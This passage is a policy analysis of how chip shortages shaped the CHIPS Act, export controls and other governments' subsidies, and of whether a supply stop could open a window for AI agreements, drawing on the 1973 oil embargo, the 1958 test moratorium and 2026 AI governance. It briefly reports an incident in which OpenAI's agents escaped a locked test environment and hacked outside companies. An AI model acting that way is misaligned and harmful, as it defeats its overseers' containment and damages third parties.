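The bill's sponsors gave their reasons in June 2020, about six months before carmakers warned of a chip shortage. In Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors* (2020), Warner complains that American complacency had let competitors, "including adversaries", catch up, and Representative Michael McCaul accuses the Chinese Communist Party of trying to dominate the whole supply chain. None of the sponsors mentions a shortage. The industry's lobby made the same case that day in Semiconductor Industry Association's *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing,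 Innovation* (2020), pointing to the subsidies that other countries offered. Two weeks later, according to Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S* (2020), a second bipartisan group of senators, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, introduced another bill to support chip production.

Breaking Defense (2020) attributed the Senate's July vote to both parties' fear of depending on overseas manufacturers, "particularly and explicitly those based in China".

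An earlier supply shock could still have made members of Congress more receptive to the bill. Its sponsors introduced it three months into the pandemic, when countries had just run short of masks and medical supplies, and they did talk about securing the supply chain. But their announcement does not mention the pandemic, and Washington was already using chip restrictions against Huawei, a Chinese company, that spring.

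### What the shortage added

In January 2021, Congress passed a law creating a programme but did not fund it. CSIS's *The CHIPS for America Act* found that Congress still had not agreed on the money more than a year later, although both parties supported the idea. The shortage probably helped Congress reach agreement. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, presented her department's survey as proof that Congress had to pass the funding quickly.

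The shortage may also have made the programme bigger. The bill of June 2020 proposed a $10 billion fund to match state and local incentives for factories, and the Act of 2022 provided $39 billion. The tax credit, however, fell from 40% in the bill to 25% in the Act. Foreign subsidies may also explain the larger sum. Senator John Cornyn argued for the money in June 2021 by listing what other governments were spending and saying that the United States had to keep up (Congressional Record, *Semiconductors*, 2021). He spoke of an interruption in supply as something that might happen, although carmakers had already been losing production for months.

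A year later, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada connected the shortage to the prices of cars, televisions and refrigerators, and named a company in her state that needed chips for cancer treatment machines (Congressional Record, 2022). That July, Freking reported for the Associated Press that Biden had called the shortage the main reason for rising car prices. On the day of the final Senate vote, Schumer promised that the bill would make cars and washing machines cheaper in the long run, and also presented it as a way to outcompete China (Congressional Record, *CHIPS Act of 2022*, 2022).

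In 2022, Schumer told the Senate that he and the bill's sponsors had pushed for chip programmes in 2020 to address a "growing chip shortage", but they had not mentioned a shortage at the time. Speeches from 2022 are therefore poor evidence of what motivated Congress in 2020.

The Senate supported the unfunded programme by 96 to 4 in 2020 and the funded one by 64 to 33 in 2022, with 17 Republicans in favour, according to EY's *Senate passes $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill, 64-33, aimed at keeping US competitive* (2022). Because the second bill funded the programme and also included a great deal of science spending, the vote totals can't show whether the shortage won over any senators. The Center for Growth and Opportunity describes both a global chip shortage and concern about China's control of chip production as the background to the vote.

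The CHIPS Act's awards are better evidence of its purpose. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), about 59% went to projects for leading-edge processors, 20% to leading-edge memory and only 10% to current and older chips, although the department's own survey had found the worst bottlenecks in older chips. Four companies, TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung, received 84% of all grants and loans. Leading-edge factories cost far more than factories for older chips, so these shares exaggerate the difference in priority. Even so, a programme designed mainly to prevent another car-chip shortage would have spent more on car chips. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described older chips as a weak point that Congress might want to address.

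The export controls of October 2022 are even harder to explain as a response to the shortage. They limited China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make advanced processors and memory. A government worried only about supply would want more chip factories worldwide, but restricting the machines leads to fewer. Memory prices were also falling by then. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the previous month that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

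Rivalry therefore determined the direction of American policy, while the shortage made it more urgent, gave its supporters public arguments and perhaps increased its budget. The CHIPS Act came too late to relieve the shortage that had helped it pass. The Commerce Department announced the first final award in September 2024, and the last project is due for completion in 2033. Chip companies responded sooner to the prospect of subsidies. According to a working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, they began hiring for the new factories in June 2021, when the Senate first voted for the money.

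### What other governments did

| | Main public support | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Chips Act, in force since 2023, meant to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money | Produce 20% of the world's chips by 2030 and prepare for supply crises |
| Japan | About ¥3.9 trillion over three budget years from 2021, then a plan for at least ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 | Secure chips for domestic industry and return to leading-edge production |
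| South Korea | A 15% tax credit for large chipmakers from 2023, and a 26 trillion won package in 2024, mostly loans | Keep its lead in memory and grow in other chips |
| China | State funds of about 139, 204 and 344 billion yuan, launched in 2014, 2019 and 2024 | Reduce dependence on foreign chips |

These totals are not comparable, because the European one includes private investment, the Korean one is mostly loans, and the Chinese one leaves out local governments. In 2021, Senator Cornyn gave figures of $35 billion for the European Union, $65 billion for South Korea and $150 billion for China, but he was seeking funding and had no reason to choose low estimates.

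China fits the shortage explanation worst, because it had committed the first two funds before any car factory stopped. A different supply shock did strengthen its resolve. In 2018 the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American components, and ZTE had to halt most of its operations until the United States lifted the ban. Chinese leaders learned that a foreign government could close down one of their largest technology companies, and later American controls have reinforced that lesson.

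Europe is the best case for the claim that shortages cause technology nationalism, because it has a large car industry and was less absorbed than Washington by a contest with China. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a chips law in September 2021, she cited both production lines slowed by a lack of chips and the need for "tech sovereignty". A shortage that began when carmakers cancelled chip orders had led a fairly open economy to argue for chipmaking in terms of national power. The law is more closely tied to shortages than the American one, because it lets the Commission monitor supply and, in a crisis, require subsidised factories to fill priority orders. Its target for Europe's share of the global chip market was less realistic. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission forecast that the share would be only 11.7% in 2030.

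A factory subsidised to protect against shortages can make it easier to build a more advanced one later. Japan first responded to the shortage by paying part of the cost of a TSMC factory in Kumamoto that makes older chips for cars and cameras. TSMC is now building a leading-edge factory next door, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the first project made the second easier by establishing suppliers, training programmes and good relations with local partners.

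### Whether allies cooperated

American technology nationalism was mostly concerned with where factories were located and little with who owned them. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix received 48% of the American grants and loans. The original bill also offered $750 million for a common fund with countries that agreed to coordinate their chip policies, and the final Act kept a smaller fund for international cooperation.

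Governments cooperated only modestly on shortages. The United States and the European Union set up an early-warning system for disruptions and promised to tell each other about their subsidies, so that companies could not use one government's offer to get more from the other. But they still competed for the same factories. Germany promised Intel nearly €10 billion for a site in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025. Senator John Cornyn's list of "competitors" spending tens of billions on chips included the European Union and South Korea along with China.

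Allies coordinated more closely against China. In 2023, after months of American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands, where the other leading makers of chipmaking machines are based, introduced their own export controls. The early-warning system only required governments to exchange information, but these controls cost Dutch and Japanese companies sales. The two governments gave up more to counter a rival than they had to help their allies through any shortage.

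### From grants to shareholdings and tariffs

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs were a better way to bring factories to the United States. That August he threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that built in the country. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thought federal money should cover no more than 4% of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron met that standard by promising to invest more. Samsung's award still amounted to 12.8% of its planned spending.

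When the US government converted Intel's grants into a shareholding in August 2025, it gave up some control over when Intel would build in exchange for more control over who would own the factories. It released Intel from the construction milestones in the original contract and gained the right to buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its factories. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale.

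The grants also continue in a different form. The Congressional Research Service had found no cancelled awards by July 2026, and Congress has raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% for factories that start construction before the end of 2026. But twelve companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting for a final decision in June. The programme has outlasted the shortage and survived a president who wanted to abolish it, which suggests that fear of another shortage was not the only reason for its support.

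### Rare earths and Nexperia

China has responded by using its own position in the supply chain. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it added seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some car factories abroad had to stop production. In October it announced much broader rules, which covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, Beijing suspended those rules for a year.

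Akimitsu explains that such controls work because gallium is too small a part of a product's cost for its price to matter much, but the manufacturer can't do without it. Gallium production scores about 9,800 out of 10,000 on the concentration index used earlier for chip suppliers. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore and isn't rare. The near-monopoly comes from where companies have built processing plants, so other governments can build their own. In January 2026 the United States offered the mining company USA Rare Earth $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for shares. It used CHIPS Act money, which Congress had voted for chip production, to help counter Chinese controls on minerals.

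The dispute over Nexperia shows how a government can cause a shortage while trying to prevent one. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips that nearly every car contains. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law on the supply of goods to take control of the company's major decisions, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. Four days later China banned exports of Nexperia's products from the company's Chinese plants, which package roughly 70% of its chips. Carmakers in several countries cut production or warned that they would have to. China began to grant exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

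The chips in this dispute were similar to those that ran short in 2021, not leading-edge ones. This time governments caused the interruption, and each side could cite the other's action as proof that it needed more control. Supply shocks and technology nationalism can therefore reinforce each other, even when the first shock is an accident.

### The memory shortage

The memory shortage that began in 2025 has so far produced different politics. In June 2026 an industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent help because AI data centres were taking so much memory that carmakers, medical companies and telecoms firms might face higher prices (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). The coalition was complaining about other buyers, many of them American, rather than about a foreign government.

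This shortage has made Chinese supply more attractive. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes American companies that can't get enough conventional memory and are weighing their immediate needs against the longer-term risks of buying Chinese chips. Such buyers have a reason to lobby for fewer restrictions, while Washington may see their purchases as a security threat. The 2022 export controls also covered machines for making advanced memory, so they may have reduced the world's supply of it in 2026.

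The memory shortage suggests that different shocks can push governments in different directions. A shortage that no foreign country caused can divide domestic industries and push some of them toward the rival's suppliers. Buyers can't easily turn to those suppliers if the rival caused the shortage, as in a blockade.

### Whether more factories calm the race

Subsidies might make the next supply shock less frightening. If several countries can make advanced chips, an earthquake or blockade in one of them removes less of the world's supply, and governments have less reason to fear that a rival could cut them off.

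A rough calculation for the same 24-month stop in Taiwan shows how much chip factories elsewhere would help, assuming the world's installed AI compute had been doubling every nine months beforehand. Without the stop, compute would have reached 6.3 times its starting level. If factories elsewhere had been making 10% of new chips and held their output steady, it would reach only about 1.2 times that level. If they had been making 40%, it would reach about 1.7 times. Quadrupling the capacity outside Taiwan would therefore reduce the shortfall from a factor of 5.4 to 3.7, a worthwhile improvement, though the shock would still be enormous.

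Even this benefit requires both chip factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan, and it arrives slowly. Intel has delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and Micron has delayed its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030. But TSMC has moved its second Arizona factory up from 2028 to 2027 because AI customers want the chips.

TSMC's reason points to a weakness in the argument, because extra factories built to protect against shortages also speed up the AI race. Nobody keeps a $20 billion factory idle as a precaution, so in normal years the owners sell the chips to whoever pays most, and at present that is often an AI developer. If demand falls, the risk for governments is overcapacity, which Howell raises for memory. Countries with subsidised factories and too few customers tend to accuse each other of dumping chips at a loss.

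Less dependence also weakens a deterrent, since a country that can replace a rival's chips or minerals has less to lose from a crisis. Securing supply reduces fear most when a shortage is accidental or involves allies, because the fear then is of running out. American and Chinese officials also fear what the other side would do with a lead, and a chip factory in Arizona doesn't reduce that fear.

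### Signs of insurance and signs of denial

After a shock, nearly every government will describe its measures as protection against the next one, so the most useful check is whether a measure adds to the world's supply or reduces it. Subsidies, stockpiles and new mines add to it. Export bans on chips, machines or minerals don't, and they count as protection only when a country is keeping scarce goods for its own hospitals and factories until the shortage ends.

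A government that wants secure supply should also be willing to fund foreign companies and accept imports from several friendly countries. The American programme fits much of this description because it paid TSMC and Samsung. But it also contains guardrails, described in Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), that stop recipients from using the money to support further investment in countries of concern. A government could want those rules to protect its subsidies or to slow China down, so the rules alone don't establish its motive.

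The conditions for ending a measure show its purpose more clearly. Measures meant as insurance can shrink when stocks recover or enough new factories open. If officials tie a restriction to the rival's capabilities, or tighten it after supply has returned to normal, they are trying to keep the rival behind. The October 2022 controls clearly had that aim. China's rare-earth rules look more like bargaining, since Beijing imposed them in response to American measures and suspended the broadest ones as part of a deal.

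The 2021 shortage was mainly in older chips, while the contest with China was over advanced ones, so the CHIPS Act awards showed whether Washington cared more about the shortage or the contest. If Taiwan stopped producing AI chips, awards would no longer show this, because the same chips would be both scarce and contested, and a new leading-edge factory would serve both purposes. Rivals would have to judge each other's motives by export rules and by whether anyone offered to share the first supplies.

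## Whether a break gives time for norms and agreements

A chip shortage could also lead rivals to negotiate. If everyone has to wait for chips anyway, they might use the time to agree on what happens once supply recovers.

### Why a stop might make a deal cheaper

A developer that agrees to pause gives up less progress during a shortage, because the shortage would have slowed it anyway. Suppose that six months into a 24-month shortage, rivals consider a 30-month freeze on larger training runs. The shortage would have prevented most of those runs for the next 18 months, so the freeze would delay each rival by about 12 months instead of 30. Leaders who would refuse a 30-month delay in a normal year might accept a 12-month one.

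Developers give up less by agreeing to a freeze during a chip shortage, but the difference is smaller than it seems because they can still train on the chips they already have. The freeze also adds only 12 months of restraint to what the shortage would have imposed anyway. The real sacrifice comes when deliveries resume and each signatory has new chips and a strong temptation to use them. An agreement signed during a shortage therefore needs rules that take effect automatically at that point, and nobody will have tested them.

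A break also gives negotiators time. It takes months to agree on how to count a rival's chips or how to tell whether a data centre is running a large training job. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it will have grown 16-fold by the time a limit that takes two years to negotiate comes into force. During a stop, the quantities being negotiated would hardly change.

A shock may also leave rivals unsure who will be ahead afterwards. A government that could end up ahead or behind has a reason to prefer rules it would accept in either position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly finds that more uncertainty about the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

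### Policy windows and critical junctures

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of why crises sometimes produce new policy. It describes three largely independent "streams": problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets advocates join the three. It closes when attention moves on, key people leave office, officials feel they have done enough, or nobody has a workable proposal.

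Kingdon argues that a crisis mostly helps ideas that already exist. The CHIPS Act fits this pattern, since the bill predated the shortage that helped it pass. A halt in chip supply would similarly favour whatever AI proposals were already circulating when it began, including some to race harder.

Historians and political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a bigger opening. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. They compare how long the juncture lasts with how long its effects last. If a two-year chip stop produced rules that survived for twenty years, the effects would last ten times as long as the juncture. They also stress that a juncture can end in a "near miss", when change was possible but things went back to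 how they were.

Hillel Soifer's *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2012) separates permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which determine what replaces the old arrangement. A shortage could create permissive conditions by temporarily making restraint a small sacrifice, but an agreement would still need productive conditions.

These theories work better for explaining the past than for predicting. Someone who starts from a successful reform can nearly always find a crisis shortly before it, and researchers less often study the crises that led to no reform.

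### Hostility, attention and stalling

Anger is one reason a break might produce no agreement. A government that believes its rival caused the shortage will hesitate to sign anything that leaves the rival better off, and any politician who proposes a deal will be accused of rewarding an attack.

During a blockade of Taiwan, the officials who might negotiate about AI would also have little attention to spare for it, because they would be dealing with a possible war, a stock market crash and hospitals that needed equipment. Few people handle these subjects even in calm times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who set up the American AI dialogue with China, is also the lead US official on overall relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

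A government with time and goodwill might still stall if it expects to be stronger once supply returns. Suppose a deal today is worth 50 to a state. It thinks it could get a deal worth 60 after the chips arrive, but it will be left with 30 if the talks collapse before then. With *q* as the chance that the talks survive, it does better by waiting if:

60q + 30(1 − q) > 50, which simplifies to q > 2/3

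A rival could offer 55 now, which would raise the required chance to 83%. This offer works only if the rival doesn't also expect to be stronger later. If two states each expect to get 60 out of 100 later, both will wait, even though they can't both be right.

Negotiating a long-lasting agreement can make the stalling worse. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can enforce a deal more easily but have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for years. Rules for the whole future of AI would last about as long as any agreement can.

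### The oil embargo of 1973

On 16 October 1973, ten days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the Gulf producers raised the posted price of their oil by 70%. Arab producers announced production cuts the next day. Within days they also stopped shipments to the United States, which was resupplying Israel, and they soon embargoed the Netherlands. The net loss peaked in December at about 4.4 million barrels a day, around 9% of the supply outside the communist countries. By January the posted price was almost four times its level at the start of October.

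The oil-importing countries didn't cooperate at first. France and Britain sought their own deals with producers, and most European governments avoided openly helping the Dutch. The oil companies did more to spread the shortage, by sending non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil elsewhere. No large importer escaped the shortage, and none could get its old price back by being friendly to the producers.

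In December 1973 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed that the main oil-consuming countries work together. Thirteen governments met in Washington in February 1974. France objected that a bloc of buyers would provoke the producers and refused to join the follow-up work, but the other twelve went ahead. In November 1974, sixteen countries signed an agreement that the new International Energy Agency (IEA) would administer. France did not join the agency until 1992.

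The members promised to hold emergency oil stocks equal to 60 days of net imports, later 90. If the group lost 7% of its supply, each member would cut its consumption by 7% and they would share the available oil. If it lost 12%, each would cut by 10%. Governments and oil companies had to report stocks and shipments to the agency, so members could check whether others were complying.

The agreement did not include the producers who had caused the shortage. It prepared the buyers for the next cutoff and strengthened their position against the producers. A wider conference in Paris, which included producers and developing countries, ran from 1975 to 1977 and ended without an agreement on oil prices or supply.

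The timing does not fit well with the idea that a break itself creates the opening for an agreement. Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, eight months before the buyers signed their agreement. High prices kept pressure on the buyers after the shortage had eased. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supply in 1979, importers bid against each other again and never activated the formal sharing system. The IEA did not coordinate a release of stocks until 1991.

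A similar agreement after a chip blockade would probably link the United States with Europe, Japan and South Korea. They might promise to share the first new accelerators or to keep spare packaging capacity. Unlike oil, chips would make a poor reserve because they lose value each year in storage. The agreement might calm competition among the allies without slowing their race with China, and it could even speed up that race by helping the allies restart together.

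### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 was a chosen break, since the nuclear powers could have gone on testing. Public fear of fallout had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Talks on a treaty opened that October. After a last rush of tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped by early November.

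Each country had made its own promise, with no treaty or inspections to back it. The talks then ran into trouble over verification. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and an American physicist showed that a large cavity could muffle a bomb. The United States wanted more inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit that might have settled the main differences collapsed.

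The break lasted almost three years, longer than the 24-month chip stop, but the negotiators didn't finish a treaty. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. On 30 October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. By the Arms Control Association's count, countries carried out 178 nuclear tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958. Weapons laboratories had kept designing throughout the moratorium, so they had many new designs to test.

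The broken moratorium also made another one harder to agree on. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". A chip shortage at least avoids this danger, because developers break no promise when they resume work.

The agreement came after another shock, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In July, American, British and Soviet negotiators meeting in Moscow took less than two weeks to complete a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could move quickly because the United States and Britain had proposed a text for a partial ban the year before, and because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they still disagreed about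 inspections.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

### What the successful agreements had

In both successful cases, a usable proposal existed early on. European countries had rules on oil stocks before the embargo, and the 1963 treaty was based on an earlier draft. In 1958, by contrast, the negotiators had a technical report on monitoring stations but no text that both sides could accept.

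Both successes were also limited to what the parties could check. The IEA's members reported stocks to a common body, and the treaty covered only tests that outsiders could detect. The moratorium covered underground tests, which nobody could fully verify, and the resulting suspicion used up most of the time the moratorium had provided.

The parties to the successful agreements had also suffered a shared harm. Every oil importer paid higher prices, and fallout drifted across borders no matter which country had tested the bomb. During the moratorium, by contrast, each side worried that the other would gain more from the next series of tests.

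Two cases that differ in many other ways can't show which of these conditions was necessary, but they are evidence that time alone isn't enough. In a chip stop, an agreement may also depend on whether the rivals see themselves as victims of the same accident, and whether anyone has a draft based on counting things both sides can observe. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so a limit on new sites would be easier to check than a limit on the research inside them. Such a limit would repeat the compromise of 1963, with the same risk that competition moves to activities nobody is monitoring.

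### The letter of July 2026

American developers and officials made several new commitments and proposals on AI during a memory shortage in 2026. The year is therefore a useful test, although the shortage was mild compared with a complete stop.

In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter with 1,171 signatures on an early count. Their only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

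Two worries prompted the letter. The signatories thought companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast to control. They were also worried by an incident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July, in which its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter appeared a week later with more than a thousand signatures, so it was probably already in preparation, and the incident may have opened a policy window for an existing proposal, as Kingdon would expect.

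The letter is not binding and does not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a supportive commentary, thezvi argues that this is why so many people signed. Someone could endorse preparing to slow down without agreeing that it was time to do so, or on the reasons for it. The signatures therefore show only that many people in the industry want the option to slow down. A signatory might still oppose every actual slowdown.

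The letter's best contribution may be what John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, called "common knowledge". If each company privately wants coordination but thinks the others don't, nobody will propose it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing in statements to CNN. Meta declined to comment. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the letter, argued that nobody can reliably build the capabilities for pacing during a crisis, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. If she is right, companies would do better to start building them before a shortage, which would then be a good time to use them.

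### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

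The accord followed a series of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording on models that hack into other systems to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all of which signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

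None of the four layers limits speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan applies his race model to the accord and finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits change neither the prize nor the value of a head start, so a lab would need as strong a reason as before to accept another month of delay.

Audits could still make labs do more safety work, and Gan estimates how much that would help. He raises the share of compute that every lab spends on safety and lets the labs choose their research share again:

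| Compute spent on safety | Research share the racing labs choose | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |

More safety work makes each month of delay less valuable, because less danger remains for the delay to remove, so the labs race faster. The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old research share, but they raise that share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

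The accord mentions the possibility of putting the four layers into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still leave each lab free to choose its speed. Gan's percentages depend on a scenario with a very high starting risk, and he doesn't model how well the audits would work. But the basic point doesn't depend on his percentages, because a company can pass every audit in the accord and still gain by finishing before its rivals.

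A shortage wouldn't fill this gap, because it would reduce every lab's compute without settling how much of the remainder goes into research. But the accord does have one feature that negotiators could build on, the outside auditor. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that auditors who also tracked internal models could ease the fear of a hidden lead, but companies don't currently have to publish the audit results.

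### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line on which each side could report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

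Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech in which Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These modest aims resemble the hotline of 1963 more than the test ban. A warning line works even if both countries race at full speed, which is probably why they could agree on it.

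Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Without an agreed text, the two sides could not settle which decisions count as major, and neither could show that the other had broken the promise.

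The promise also covers only how armies use AI and doesn't limit its development. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy wouldn't affect the military understanding and that American labs had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments were also in dispute over chips that week. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

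Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce between their countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Including AI in the trade talks gave the AI discussions an existing forum, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

### New rules and proposed laws

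In June, Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline, as Newsday (2026) notes. The main worry behind the order was AI-enabled cyberattacks. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge. Fear of losing the race therefore shaped even a voluntary delay, and the order doesn't cover training.

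Officials held back some releases more firmly with an older tool, export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with them, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These measures forced delays in customers' access to finished models, but a developer can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to sell the last one.

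Binding laws on frontier developers mostly concern transparency and risk management. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. The Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model, but neither law limits the overall pace of research. The EU adopted its law in 2024 and California passed its own in 2025, both before the memory shortage.

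The proposals to limit the speed of AI development had not been adopted as of December 2026. UA.News describes five principles that Dario Amodei published on 30 November as a basis for federal law. One would restrict AI systems that improve their successors without human involvement, starting with a period of roughly 60 to 90 days in which a developer couldn't use a much more powerful new model for that work. Another would slow frontier development directly, either by capping the compute that companies devote to capability research or, as Amodei prefers, by banning the training and deployment of models above a certain capability unless adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI's leaders proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people, but didn't say who would enforce it.

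Amodei's speed limit could be a compute cap or a capability threshold, and the two would work differently in a shortage. If Congress capped compute at twice the most that any developer used on the day a stop began, the cap might affect nobody until deliveries resumed, when it would slow the restart. Companies might accept the cap because its effect would be delayed, but they would also have two years to lobby for its removal. A capability threshold could restrict developers during the stop, since a shortage doesn't prevent better algorithms from pushing a model past it.

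By then the Republicans had also lost ground in the midterm elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington changes. Trump still opposed rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. Any opening for a federal law in 2027 would come from the elections and the incidents (in Kingdon's terms, politics and a visible problem), and chips would have little to do with it.

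### What shortage contributed

Between them, the letter, the accord and the American account of the dialogue cite models that had escaped their tests, cyberattacks and the prospect of AI that builds better AI as reasons for acting. None of them cites the memory shortage. When companies asked Washington for help with the shortage in June, they wanted more memory.

Scarcity played a larger part in relations with China, mostly as something to bargain over. The AI dialogue was part of trade talks that also covered extending the truce reached after the 2025 dispute over tariffs and rare earths. That dispute had shown both governments how much damage cutting off supplies could do, which may have helped create the habit of meeting that AI officials later used. But the chip restrictions were also a continuing source of complaint for Beijing, which had a new objection to them on 16 November.

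The 2026 shortage contributed little to norms and agreements, but a severe stop could do more. Compute kept growing that year and developers kept releasing stronger models, so leaders had nearly as much to lose from a pause as in any other year. The shortage therefore didn't show whether restraint becomes easier once everybody has already stopped.

It did show that incidents and shortages affect the case for slowing down differently. An incident gives people a reason to slow down by showing that the technology is dangerous, possibly to its own developers. A shortage reduces what a country gives up by slowing down, but it most obviously suggests that the country needs more chips. A stop would be most likely to lead to a limit on the speed of AI development if it came soon after a serious incident, while officials still remembered why they might want one. Even then, they would be starting from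 an incident line, a set of audits for six American companies and some unilateral proposals. They would have no public draft of a speed limit that the US and Chinese governments had both considered.

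## What rivals did when leading developers paused in 2026

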